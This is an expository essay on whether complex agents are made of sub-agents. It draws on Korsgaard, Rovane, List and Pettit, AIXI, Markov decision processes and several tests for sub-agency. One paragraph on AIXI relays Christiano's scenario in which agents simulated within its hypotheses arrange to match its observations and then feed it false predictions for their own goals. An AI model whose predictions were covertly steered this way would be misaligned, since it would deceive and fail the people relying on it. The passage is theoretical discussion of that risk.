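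If thinking is an inner conversation, people who rarely talk to themselves should have trouble thinking. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) selected participants from 1,037 people who had answered a questionnaire, which asked, for example, whether they thought about problems by having a conversation with themselves. They compared 47 people who reported a lot of inner speech with 46 who reported little:

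| Task | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words recalled in the right order, out of 5 | 4.19 | 3.69 |
| Similar-sounding words recalled in the right order, out of 5 | 3.43 | 3.02 |
| Rhymes with similar spelling recognised | 92.0% | 84.5% |
| Rhymes with different spelling recognised | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Correct answers when switching tasks without a cue | 94.6% | 93.2% |

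In the rhyming task, participants saw two pictures, such as a sock and a clock, and had to decide whether their names rhymed. In the switching task, they alternated between adding 3 to a number and subtracting 3 from one, with no reminder of which came next. People with more inner speech did significantly better at recall and rhyming, but there was no significant difference in switching. The advantage disappeared among participants who said they had talked aloud, so it seems to come from using words, whether silently or aloud.

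Switching is the most relevant task here because Vygotsky thought that inner speech helps people direct their own behaviour. People who reported little inner speech kept track of what to do next about as well as the others, perhaps because they used another method. However, the study was large enough to detect only medium or large effects, and relied on people's own reports of their inner speech.

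The study also doesn't show that anyone has no inner speech at all. Lind (2025) makes this objection in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, and many participants in the low group did report having some. A follow-up commentary, *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*, treats the lack of inner speech as a matter of experience, which calls for a method that aims to describe experience faithfully. One such method asks people at random moments what was in their minds. Nedergaard and Lupyan report that about 22% of the answers describe a definite thought without words, images or other symbols. One woman was wondering whether a friend would arrive in a car or a pickup truck, but experienced no words or pictures.

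Vygotsky's view that inner speech is extremely abbreviated offers a possible reply. If someone asks why a clock has stopped and hears "the clock fell", only "fell" is new to her. A person talking to herself could leave out everything else, and speech this short might not feel like speech. But this reply makes the theory much harder to test, since people's reports could no longer count against it.

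Everyone in the study had grown up talking to other people, so it can't show whether they would have become selves without doing so. But the people with little inner speech could answer a questionnaire about their own thoughts, which requires treating oneself as an object. Adults can apparently remain selves in Mead's sense without much inner conversation, even if they needed conversation with others to become selves.

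### Combat and constitution

When a person wants something others would condemn, knowing what they would think doesn't determine what she does. In Plato's *Republic*, Leontius saw some corpses by the executioner and wanted to look at them, but was disgusted with himself for wanting to. He covered his face for a while, then ran up to the bodies and angrily told his eyes to take their fill. Plato argues that one thing can't want and refuse the same object in the same respect at the same time, so the soul must have parts. He names three: reason, appetite and spirit, roughly the source of anger and pride.

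Christine Korsgaard contrasts two ways of understanding these parts in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (1999). On what she calls the combat model, reason and appetite fight and the stronger one determines what the body does, so Leontius looked because his appetite was stronger. But this model leaves nothing for Leontius himself to do, as he is only the place where the fight happens. If his reason had won, the action would have been no more his own, since one force in him would still have defeated another.

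On the constitutional model, the parts have roles. Plato compares the soul to a city with rulers, soldiers and workers, and Korsgaard takes this to describe how a person decides. Appetite makes a proposal, reason decides whether to act on it, and spirit carries out the decision. Reason rules because ruling is its job, not because it is the strongest part. Sparta goes to war when its authorities decide to in the way its constitution lays down, not when a Spartan attacks an Athenian in a private quarrel. Korsgaard thinks an action likewise belongs to a person when it comes from her constitution, not just from something in her.

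This is an argument for organisation, but it doesn't show that the parts are sub-agents. Appetite could "propose" food by sending a simple hunger signal, with no beliefs about food. Reason is harder to explain this way, because to decide well it would have to understand the proposal, the circumstances and the person's other plans, which is nearly everything the person understands. If it were a sub-agent, it would be very like the little man in the head. Alternatively, "reason" could be a name for how the whole person decides, but then there is only one agent, and her constitution describes how she works.

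### Where deliberation is unified

In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), Carol Rovane uses deliberation to determine where one person ends and another begins. In her view, a person is an agent that others can reason with and that is committed to bringing everything it believes and wants into a single view of what would be best to do. She argues that people achieve this unity because they care about projects that require it, and that having a human body doesn't guarantee it.

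A person could therefore extend over several bodies. If two women ran a farm together, pooled everything they knew and wanted, and settled each question from a single point of view, Rovane would count them as one person, provided they did this thoroughly enough. One body could also hold several persons if it had several separate points of view, and what mattered from one never counted in another. The professor and the logger might be an example. The woman deciding whether to go for a run is one person, because she weighs her warm bed against her promise in a single deliberation, however hard she finds it.

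Rovane's view leaves less room for nesting than it might seem to. If each farmer still reaches her own overall verdict on what to do, their deliberation isn't unified. If both have given up separate verdicts, one larger person has replaced two smaller ones in decisions about the farm. The women might still be sub-agents in the weaker sense of having goals and information, but the larger person wouldn't be made of smaller persons.

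The farmers also have separate feelings. Mead remarks that only the person with a toothache has access to it, and he distinguishes this from self-consciousness. Rovane can likewise say that sharing a deliberation doesn't require sharing a toothache. (Whether one conscious being can contain others is a separate question.)

### Three judges and two majorities

Mead thought that once selves exist, they can build a more elaborate society and become its organs. List and Pettit think many groups of people are themselves agents. They base one of their main arguments on a puzzle from legal theory, which Pettit named the discursive dilemma.

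Three judges have to decide whether a defendant must pay damages. They agree that he must pay if and only if he had a valid contract and broke it. They vote as follows:

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he break it? | Must he pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each judge is consistent, the court reaches inconsistent findings by two votes to one: that there was a contract, that he broke it, and that he doesn't have to pay. This resembles the problem of the committee that ranked fruits by majority, except that the judges are combining beliefs instead of preferences.

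Changing the number of votes needed doesn't help. Suppose the court applies the same rule to every claim, counts all judges equally and always accepts either a claim or its opposite. If two votes are enough, it accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion, as in the table. If two votes are not enough, it must accept the claims with only one vote, which are that there was no valid contract, that he didn't break it and that he must pay. These are inconsistent too. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved a general theorem of this kind for any group of two or more people who judge suitably connected questions, as long as the procedure has to work for every combination of consistent individual views.

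The court can avoid inconsistency by voting only on the premises and drawing the conclusion from them. The defendant must then pay, although two of the three judges think he shouldn't. The court can instead vote only on the conclusion, but then it can't give the majority's view on the two premises as its reasons.

In another of Pettit's examples, the group reaches a conclusion that all its members reject. The workers who own a firm are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do so if the danger is serious, the device would work and they can bear the loss. One of three workers doubts the danger, another doubts the device and the third can't bear the loss. If they vote on each premise separately, each passes by two votes to one, and the firm buys the device even though none of them thinks it should.

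Groups often face such questions months apart. If the court ruled in March that the contract was valid and in April that the defendant broke it, people would expect it to order payment in May, even if most of the judges opposed payment by then. A group that others can rely on must let its earlier judgments constrain its later ones. This is why List and Pettit think a group agent needs attitudes of its own, which may differ from those of most or even all of its members. These attitudes still depend entirely on what the members do and how the group is organised.

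The dilemma shows less about agency than about how to combine judgments. A clerk could apply the court's procedure by counting two votes and checking whether both passed, and a procedure that simple doesn't make the court an agent. The voters needn't be agents either. If three fire detectors each measure smoke and heat, and an alarm should sound only when both are present, the detectors' majorities on smoke, heat and the alarm can be inconsistent in the same way as the judges'. So if a person's decisions combine judgments from different parts of her brain, her views can't simply be the majority view on each question, but this is true whether or not those parts are sub-agents.

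### Whose act it is and who is responsible

The order to pay is the court's act, even though the second and third judges disagree with it. In the workers' case, none of them could defend the purchase as her own view, but the firm can give reasons for it because it accepted all three premises. Pettit argues that groups like this can be responsible in their own right, because otherwise people could organise themselves so that their group did harm and nobody was fully to blame.

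One of his examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company. But a prosecution of the company for manslaughter failed because prosecutors couldn't show that any senior individual was guilty enough, as English law required. Holding the company responsible needn't excuse its members, who may still be to blame for voting carelessly, designing a bad procedure or carrying out an order they should have refused.

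Similarly, on the constitutional model, Leontius, rather than his appetite, is responsible for looking at the corpses. But if only well-governed acts belong to a person, people might escape blame for their worst acts. Korsgaard replies that a person can have a bad constitution, as a city can have a tyrant. Someone who organises her whole life around one obsession still governs herself, though badly, so her actions are still hers. This reply explains responsibility for lasting faults better than for a momentary lapse like that of Leontius. A lapse is more like a mob breaking into a city's armoury, which is not an act of the city, though the authorities may be to blame for leaving the door unguarded.

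On Rovane's view, responsibility depends on who deliberated. If the professor and the logger were two persons, the logger wouldn't owe the professor's debts. But they share a body, so a court couldn't imprison one without the other. If the two farmers were one person with two bodies, both would be responsible for what either did on the farm, even if the other was asleep at the time.

### Self-control as command or government

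On the combat model, a person has self-control when the right part wins, much as one of Ainslie's interests wins. If so, someone who wants more self-control should strengthen that part or weaken the other.

If self-control is a kind of government, it involves considering even the desires that end up being overruled. The runner can treat "you slept badly" as a proposal and ask whether it is a good reason to stay in bed. If she has a fever, she can stay there without losing self-control. Someone who merely commands herself to run would count this as a defeat, and she might ignore knee pain until she was injured. Kulveit's term "internal dictatorship" fits self-control that works only by command.

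The two models make different predictions about when a person will break her own rule. If she governs herself, she should break it when she has a good reason, however strong the temptation. On the combat model, only the strength of the temptation matters. This would be hard to test by asking people, because they invent good reasons when they are strongly tempted. An experimenter would have to vary the temptation and the reason separately.

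### Who does the organising?

A natural objection to Korsgaard is that organisation needs an organiser. If a person makes herself into an agent by organising her parts, she must already exist to do the organising, and if she already exists, she doesn't need to make herself. Korsgaard answers in *Self-Constitution* (2009) by comparing a person to an animal. A giraffe keeps itself in existence by eating leaves and turning them into giraffe tissue. No giraffe had to exist beforehand to start this process, and the giraffe is not a finished product separate from it. Being a person, she argues, is likewise an activity that one is always engaged in.

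The reply succeeds against the idea that an organiser must come first, since a swarm of bees can also organise itself without anyone in charge. But the comparison with a giraffe leaves unclear how a person's constitution begins. A giraffe develops from a fertilised egg that is already highly organised, whereas a newborn child has no views about which of her desires should count.

Mead's theory can fill this gap. Other people organise much of a child's conduct before she can do it herself, by telling her when to wait, whose turn it is and what belongs to whom. Once she can take their attitudes towards herself, she can organise some of her conduct on her own. Mead also describes the self as more a process than a substance, which fits well with Korsgaard's reply. This answer explains how a child becomes a self, but it depends on other people who already have selves, so it doesn't explain how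 the first selves arose.

### A self that has never met another

Mead saw this problem and answered that societies came before selves. He compared the rival view, that selves came first, to the theory that individuals created the state by making a contract. He argued that the rival view can't explain selves because it takes them for granted, whereas reproduction and cooperation for food and protection can explain early social life. Bees and ants show that complex societies can exist without minds.

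This shows that societies don't need selves. To conclude that selves need societies, Mead also assumes that nobody could explain a self without referring to other people, which is doubtful. An animal that jumps between branches has to account for its own weight, so it might come to represent itself as one object among others without knowing that others could have an opinion of it.

Mead allows that someone who already has a self could keep it in solitary confinement, because she would have herself for company. But he finds it inconceivable that a self could arise outside social experience. Gordon Gallup and his colleagues (1971) found some support for this: chimpanzees that had grown up with others learned to recognise themselves in a mirror, while those reared in isolation didn't. But the study included only a few animals, and isolation harms young chimpanzees in many ways, so the isolated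 ones may have failed for some other reason. Being a self in Mead's sense also involves much more than recognising one's face.

A solitary creature can almost certainly be an agent. Octopuses hatch without parents to care for them and live mostly alone, yet they hunt, explore and solve problems. Such an animal could also have parts with different roles, as Korsgaard's model requires, since the roles in that model need not come from society. It could not be a self by Mead's full definition, but only because that definition includes taking the attitudes of a group. Neither Mead's argument nor the evidence from chimpanzees can settle whether a solitary creature could learn to consider itself in some other way.

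## The view that an agent needs no sub-agents

Some people think a complex agent doesn't have to be made of smaller agents, though they accept that some agents, such as companies, are.

The smallest agents can't contain smaller ones, so some agents have no sub-agents. But those agents may all be very simple. A highly capable agent without sub-agents would be a better counterexample to the claim that complex agents must be made of smaller ones, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter has defined one.

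### AIXI

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes an ideal agent called AIXI that acts in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r, which is a number. If it is playing chess, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. AIXI starts without knowing what kind of world it is in. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and drops a program as soon as its output differs from what has actually happened. In cycle k it chooses the action

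a_k = arg max(a_k) Σ(o_k r_k) … max(a_m) Σ(o_m r_m) [r_k + … + r_m] × Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every program q that would output the given observations and rewards if AIXI took the given actions. Each extra bit in the length of q, ℓ(q), halves the program's weight, so simpler worlds count for more. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the last cycle, m. The other sums average over what AIXI might observe, and the maxima mean that it expects to choose its best action in every later cycle too.

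Suppose AIXI has one cycle left, and only two programs fit everything it has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12. (Real programs would be much longer.) Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. Under the shorter program, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. Under the longer one, the left lever gives nothing and the right lever gives 5. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the left lever and 0.2 × 5 = 1 for the right, so AIXI pulls the right lever.

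This definition consists of programs, weights, sums and maxima, none of which is a sub-agent, and the only rewards in it are AIXI's own. Yet Hutter reports a proof that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that AIXI gets the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, again giving more weight to simple ones.

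AIXI's performance depends on how it weights the programs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", a weighting that makes the agent almost certain that it will never get another reward if it departs from some arbitrary policy. The agent may follow that policy forever and never discover its mistake. But opponents of sub-agents need only one version of AIXI that works well to make their case.

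A more awkward problem is that AIXI's calculations may contain agents, even though its definition doesn't. Some of the programs it considers describe worlds with people or animals in them. This is usually no problem for the view, since imagining an opponent's next move doesn't make the opponent part of a chess player. But the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that such agents could influence AIXI's predictions. A short program could specify a simple universe in which intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants might work out that something like AIXI was using part of their universe to make predictions, and arrange for that part to match what AIXI observes. AIXI would then keep their program, and they could feed it a false prediction when this suited their goals.

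Nobody can calculate the weights that would show whether this happens. Even if it does, the inhabitants would be more like parasites than organs. A tapeworm is an agent inside a person and may affect how much she eats, but it isn't one of her parts, and she would be better off without it.

### An agent that is only a list

Some simpler agents don't have to imagine other worlds. A finite Markov decision process is a problem with a finite number of states and actions. When an agent takes action a in state s, it moves to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′) and receives a reward r(s, a, s′). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. The agent tries to maximise its expected total reward, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is less than 1.

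A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may take account of everything that has happened so far, and it may choose actions at random. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) proves that there is always an optimal policy that assigns one action to each state, without using earlier events or randomness, and that this policy is optimal whichever state the agent starts in. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) presents a computer-checked version of the proof.

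Suppose an animal is either rested or tired each day, and can either hunt or rest. Hunting brings 10 units of food if the animal is rested and 2 if it is tired, and leaves it tired the next day. Resting brings no food and leaves it rested. With γ = 0.9, the four possible lists have these values:

| If rested | If tired | Value starting rested | Value starting tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | Rest | 52.6 | 47.4 |
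| Hunt | Hunt | 28 | 20 |
| Rest | Hunt | 0 | 20 |
| Rest | Rest | 0 | 0 |

The proof uses the Bellman equation, which the value v of each state satisfies if the agent acts optimally:

v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)]

One can start with any guess, such as 0 for both states, and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. The first round gives 10 for rested and 2 for tired. In the second round, a tired animal that hunts gets 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, while one that rests gets 0.9 × 10 = 9, so resting is now better. Each round reduces the largest error by at least a tenth, so any starting guess leads to the same final values, 52.6 and 47.4. For each state, the optimal list contains an action that achieves the maximum. A policy with a perfect memory can't do better, because it can't get more than the maximum at any step.

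The animal's behaviour comes from a list with two lines, neither of which has desires, though someone watching might say that a hungry part and a lazy part take turns.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) points out that if the agent sees its state only partly, there may be no policy without memory that is best from every state. If the animal can't feel whether it is tired and has no memory, the best it can do is hunt with a fixed probability, about 69% if it starts rested and 64% if it starts tired, and it then expects only 34.7 or 29.4, respectively. If it remembers what it did yesterday, it can work out whether it is tired and go back to the optimal list. It therefore needs an extra part, a record of yesterday's action, but that record isn't an agent.

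AIXI remembers its entire history. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) defines it as a policy that, after every possible history, is optimal for a weighted mixture of environments. So AIXI also amounts to a list, with an action for each history instead of each state.

### Saying of a part what is true of the whole

Neither of these examples shows that real minds lack sub-agents. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett (not the Bennett who proved the Law of the Stack) and the philosopher Peter Hacker think the idea of sub-agents doesn't make sense, at least for parts of the brain. In a 2003 book, they accused neuroscientists of the "mereological fallacy", which is ascribing to a part of an animal what one can meaningfully ascribe only to the whole.

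In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, Bennett and Hacker (2006) argue that beliefs belong to the whole person, not to parts of the brain. They trace the point to Aristotle, who remarked that calling the soul angry is like saying that it weaves or builds. Similarly, the cone-shaped pulley inside a clock doesn't keep time, and an aeroplane's engines don't fly. They allow that some descriptions fit parts, since a leg can hurt. But people ascribe beliefs on the basis of behaviour that no part of the brain can exhibit. For example, a little girl who sees the cat run under the sofa shows that she thinks it is there by toddling over to look for it, or by looking puzzled when she doesn't find it.

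Dennett replied in *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology* (2007). In passages that Bennett and Hacker quote, he agrees that parts of the brain don't have fully fledged beliefs, but he thinks some of what they do is enough like guessing or deciding to justify stretching these words. In his view, part of a brain can "sort of believe" that there is an open door ahead, much as a young child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor before she really understands what a doctor is.

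Bennett and Hacker reply that the child can at least say that her father is a doctor and point to his office, whereas a part of the brain can do nothing like that. They also think such descriptions are useless to scientists, because someone who asks what the hippocampus contributes to memory learns nothing from hearing that it "sort of remembers" things for a short time.

A later book chapter, *The Nonsense View*, argues that their criticism fails by its own standards, and notes that neuroscientists who know about it don't endorse it. The criticism is also hard to extend to sub-agents that have behaviour of their own. A company's employees walk, talk and search for things, and even a white blood cell crawls after bacteria. The argument works best against brain regions, which have no behaviour separate from the animal's. But even then it is about what people can properly say about beliefs,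 while the definition of an agent used here requires only that goals and information usefully explain what something does.

An opponent of sub-agents also cannot easily combine Bennett and Hacker's argument with AIXI. Bennett and Hacker deny that computers literally calculate or remember anything, so they would be unlikely to accept a formula as an example of an agent.

### Whether the goals of a part explain anything

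The complaint about the hippocampus leads to a simpler argument that doesn't depend on the meaning of words. Parts of minds and machines do different jobs, and once we have described those jobs, saying that the parts have goals may add nothing. One of Kulveit's critics made this argument about people, accepting that the mind has components with different abilities and tendencies, but he saw little use in treating them as agents.

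A basic chess program shows what he means. One part lists the legal moves, another scores positions by rules such as counting the pieces, and a third searches for the move that leads to the best score if the opponent also plays well. Together, these parts explain why the program might give up its queen, because the search can find that doing so would win more material a few moves later. The scoring part only returns a number, and it would keep doing so even if a programmer made the search ignore that number. Saying that it wants material would not lead anyone to predict anything different.

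Dennett's own method of dividing homunculi into simpler ones seems to support the argument. Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, points out that the method gradually replaces psychological descriptions with non-psychological ones. A researcher who says that a subsystem "decides" is therefore only marking something that still has to be explained, and the complete explanation contains no homunculi.

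But the whole chess program also has a functional explanation, since a complete account of its three parts doesn't need to mention that it wants to win. If a functional explanation were enough to rule out sub-agents, it would rule out whole agents too. The difference has to be the practical one that the scoring part's rules are easy to follow and the whole program's calculations are not.

This is a good argument against sub-agents that are simple enough to understand from the design stance. It is much weaker where the parts are nearly as complicated as the whole, as in TJ's two hemispheres or a company's sales department. It also suggests that the larger the parts get, the more useful it will be to describe them in terms of goals, and limits on computing power may affect how large they get.

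### Limited memory and computation

The most common objection to AIXI is that nobody can build it. It has to consider infinitely many programs, and no general method can determine whether a program will ever produce its next output. Hutter calls AIXI "limit-computable", meaning that a computer could make a series of guesses that eventually settled on the right action, but nobody could be sure when it had. He also describes AIXItl, a version that limits the length and running time of the programs. It is computable but still far too slow to be practical, since there are more than 10^30 possible programs of up to 100 bits.

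An optimal list has a similar problem. A robot with 300 on-off sensors has 2^300 possible states, or about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Grand-Clément's theorem guarantees that the robot has an optimal list, but not that the list is small enough to store. Agents in a complicated world may therefore have to divide the work among specialised parts, and those parts may be sub-agents.

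Limited memory doesn't always make division necessary, because an agent that can't store a long list may still be able to store a short rule. "Turn left if more than half of the sensors are on" covers all 2^300 states of 300 on-off sensors. But when no such rule gives the best behaviour, dividing the work can require far less memory. Suppose a computer looks after 30 greenhouses, each with ten on-off sensors and its own heater. If the greenhouses don't affect each other and the computer's reward is the sum of the rewards from each, it can use a separate list for each greenhouse. The 30 lists have 1,024 lines each, or 30,720 in total, and work as well as a single list of 2^300 lines.

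These lists are a problem for anyone who presents the hunting animal as an agent without sub-agents, because each one is an optimal policy for its own small problem, just as the animal's list is. If having such a list makes something an agent, the greenhouse computer has 30 sub-agents. If it doesn't, the animal isn't an agent either, and the theorem provides no counterexample until the lists are longer. By Dennett's standard, the animal probably isn't an agent, because reading its two-line list is easier than interpreting the animal as an agent. But when a list has 1,024 lines, the quickest way to predict what it will do may be to assume that it keeps the tomatoes warm.

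The work can also be divided by function. One part of the computer could predict temperatures for all the greenhouses, another could score the results and a third could search for the best settings. None of these parts has a whole problem to solve, so there is much less reason to call any of them an agent. Hutter describes a practical approximation of AIXI, called MC-AIXI-CTW, that is divided roughly this way. It combines a prediction method from data compression with a search through possible futures. The program learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. Its predictor estimates what will follow each action, but doesn't skew those estimates to bring about a particular result.

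Limits on memory and computation are a good reason to expect an agent to divide its work, but whether this produces sub-agents depends on how the agent divides it. Experiments on hierarchical learning can show which kinds of division learners find.

Ngo thinks realistic agents will need sub-agents for another reason. One part of an agent may propose a clever, convoluted plan that another part can't follow but expects to fail, because similar plans have failed before. Combining everything the two parts know in a single model of the world would take a lot of resources and would probably lose some of that knowledge. He expects AIXI to become a good description of real agents only when they can plan in the world as precisely as the best programs plan in chess, a level he places well beyond superintelligence. This is a plausible reason for an agent to keep several incompatible models, but a part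 can block a plan without having goals, just as a fuse can cut off a current.

### Which claims survive

The strongest version of the claim that sub-agents are inevitable is that no complex agent could work without them. AIXI is a counterexample if we judge complexity by what an agent can do and include agents that can't be built. Restricting the claim to agents that can physically exist would exclude AIXI, but one of Ngo's critics pointed out that basic chess programs are also agents without sub-agents. Chess programs with hand-written scoring rules have beaten the best human players. If they are complex enough to count, they are also counterexamples to the weaker claims that it is always useful to describe a complex agent as made of sub-agents, and that every process that produces complex agents, including engineering, produces nested ones.

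A defender of the view that complex agents must be made of smaller ones can reply that chess is too narrow, and that a complex agent is one that can deal with many kinds of problem in a world too large to list, using limited memory and time. AIXI doesn't meet the last condition, and chess programs and MC-AIXI-CTW fall well short of the others. The defender's claim is then that evolution and learning can produce such general agents only by building them from smaller ones. Refuting it would take a general agent that one of these processes had actually produced without sub-agents, so defining an ideal agent isn't enough.

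## What distinguishes a sub-agent from a mere part

Whether we find sub-agents in a general agent that evolution or learning has produced depends on what we count as one. If we count every cell that keeps its chemistry within limits, a human being contains trillions, but if we count only parts that understand their situation, the same person may contain none. Two people could therefore agree about everything the cells do and still disagree about whether agents are made of agents.

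People in this debate use at least five tests to tell a sub-agent from a mere part. They ask whether we can predict what the part does by attributing goals to it, whether it responds strategically to its position, whether some set of beliefs and goals would make its choice the best one, whether it has a statistical boundary, and whether it is conscious.

### Whether goals predict what it does

Jan Kulveit's test is whether the intentional stance helps predict what the part does. He and Claude agree that it may be easier to predict an ant colony by supposing that it aims to survive, grow and protect its queen than by tracing how individual ants interact. The essay *A Phylogeny of Agents* gives a reason, which is that the colony adapts if someone moves the food and finds another path if someone blocks one, although each ant still follows the same simple rules.

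A part of an agent counts as a sub-agent only if treating it as having its own goal predicts its behavior better than a description of its mechanism does, and better than the goal of the whole agent does. For example, a runner's heart beats faster when she climbs a hill. Her wish to reach the top predicts this quite well, and so does a diagram of the nerves that control the heart. Supposing that the heart also wants her to reach the top doesn't improve either prediction.

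MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned part of this comparison into a number. Their measure takes a utility function and asks how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues that utility, more or less reliably, than by guessing. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, assuming that it wants cheese improves the prediction by one bit per choice. If it goes there 80% of the time, the improvement is

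0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits

If it goes there half the time, the improvement is zero. When the utility function is unknown, researchers can search a class of possible utility functions.

This measure suits people who think agency comes in degrees. But a thermostat that always turns the heater on in a cold room and off in a warm one also scores a full bit per decision, because the measure only compares how well a goal predicts behavior with how well guessing does. A high score therefore shows that a part behaves as if it had a goal. Showing that the part is a sub-agent by Kulveit's test would still require comparing the goal with the best description of the part's mechanism.

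### Whether it responds strategically to its position

Ngo has suggested a stricter test, that a sub-agent needs situational awareness. *Notes on Compositional Agency*, which reports this from a personal communication, takes it to mean that the part responds strategically to its place in the wider world to advance its own purposes.

A company might set each department's travel budget at whatever the department spent the year before. If one department books unneeded flights in December to protect its budget, it is responding to how the rest of the company will treat it, and it would stop if the rule changed. The body similarly lets unused muscles waste away, but no muscle contracts needlessly to protect its size. Only the department passes Ngo's test, although both depend on a larger system that rewards use.

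Ngo's test suits his theory of coalitions, whose members have to bargain, but it is too strict as a general definition of a sub-agent. An amoeba hunts, and many people would call it an agent even though it has no idea of its place in the world. A white blood cell hunts in much the same way, and being inside a body shouldn't raise the standard for calling it an agent. The test seems better understood as a way to pick out the sub-agents that can bargain.

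Ngo may not want a sharp line between sub-agents and mere parts. In *ricraz's Shortform*, he recommends thinking about sub-agents that consist of rules of thumb and smaller sub-agents, and that become more goal-directed at higher levels. He was criticising shard theory, which holds that a learner's values consist of many small influences, called shards, that are active in different situations. Some of its supporters had written that shards are not full sub-agents, and that most are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is. Ngo thinks this leaves out the most useful part of the idea, which is that simple influences can combine into something more like an agent.

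### Whether its choice could be uniquely best

Vanessa Kosoy, who directs AI research at ALTER, suggested a mathematical test in a LessWrong review of Kulveit's dialogue. She wasn't entirely convinced that the hierarchy matters, but agreed that someone should work out when a system of agents can count as one agent. If a person always can, people who want AI to serve human goals might not need to worry about whether humans are made of several agents.

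Her model has a set D of decisions, a set W of possible worlds and a set O of outcomes. A known process G gives the probability of each outcome for each decision and world. Someone has made the decision d*. We may ascribe intent to her if we can find a belief ζ and a utility function u for which d* is the only decision that maximises

E[u(o)], where w is drawn from ζ(d) and o from G(d, w)

ζ(d) is her belief about how likely each world is if she decides d, so she can believe that the world depends on her decision. The word "only" is essential because, if ties were allowed, an agent that liked all outcomes equally would fit any decision.

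The model treats the combined decisions of a group's members as one decision, and everyone outside the group as part of the world. A group can then have or lack collective intent, just as an individual can have or lack intent.

Kosoy's example has two players who each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. The outcome is the pair of faces that result, and nothing else in the world affects it. Suppose both toss their coins. We can explain each toss by imagining that they are playing matching pennies, in which one player wins if the faces match and the other wins if they differ. The player who wants a match may believe that her opponent can anticipate her:

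| Her decision | What she believes the other will do | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Tails | 0 |
| Tails | Heads | 0 |
| Toss | Toss | 1/2 |

Tossing is uniquely best for her. The other player wants the faces to differ and may believe that she will match any face he picks, so tossing is uniquely best for him too, and each of them has intent.

The pair does not. Between them they have nine possible decisions, and there is no opponent left for them to have beliefs about, because both players are now inside the group. If both toss, the pair's expected utility is

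¼ × [u(HH) + u(HT) + u(TH) + u(TT)]

The expected utility of tossing both coins is the average of the utilities of the four possible outcomes. It can't be higher than the largest of the four, which the pair could get for certain by picking the two faces that produce it. If all four utilities are equal, all nine decisions tie, so tossing both coins is never uniquely best. If both players had picked heads instead, the pair would have intent, because that decision is uniquely best when two heads have a utility of 1 and everything else has a utility of 0. Picking heads twice is then worth 1, while one toss and one head is worth 1/2 and two tosses are worth 1/4.

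Geometrically, the four certain outcomes are the corners of a tetrahedron, and every other decision is a point elsewhere in it. A decision has intent if its point is exposed, meaning that a flat sheet can touch the tetrahedron there and nowhere else. A sheet can do this at a corner but not at the centre, where the two tosses lie. The pair in Kosoy's example leaves its whole decision to chance, and she has remarked in another discussion that a system that selects a point that isn't exposed comes very close to leaving part of its decision to chance.

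The example proves that intent in the members doesn't guarantee intent in the group. But the test is far too permissive. If two strangers in different cities each put a coin heads up on a table, the pair counts as having collective intent, because we can invent a utility function that favors exactly that result. A spark plug that fires and a crowd whose members all act without randomness pass for the same reason.

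The problem gets worse when the outcome includes the outside world. Suppose it also records whether it rains. We can then ascribe to the coin-tossing pair a preference for dry weather and a belief that it will stay dry if they both toss and rain otherwise. Tossing is now better for them than any other choice. The model allows absurd beliefs like this one, so once the outcome records anything outside the group's control, every decision has intent.

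Kosoy calls the model extremely simplistic and expects a full theory to need several other pieces, beginning with a better account of single agents. One natural fix is to allow only beliefs and goals that are simple to describe. That rule alone would exclude the superstition about rain, but a hanging chain would still wrongly qualify as an agent, because it takes the shape with the least potential energy and so has a very short utility function.

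### Whether it has a statistical boundary

Kulveit, Ngo and Kosoy start with a candidate part and ask what it does. Some researchers instead try to find the parts by looking for statistical boundaries.

The usual tool is the Markov blanket, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in the 1980s. A blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of something from the outside, so that anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking outside. If μ is the internal state, η the external state and b the state of the blanket, then

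P(μ, η | b) = P(μ | b) × P(η | b)

Imagine a cell with sugar outside it half the time. A receptor on its surface detects whether there is sugar with 90% accuracy, and an enzyme inside follows the receptor 90% of the time. The enzyme therefore matches the sugar 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, so the inside and the outside are related. But once we know that the receptor is on, the chance that the enzyme is active is 90% whether there is sugar or not, so the receptor is a blanket for the enzyme.

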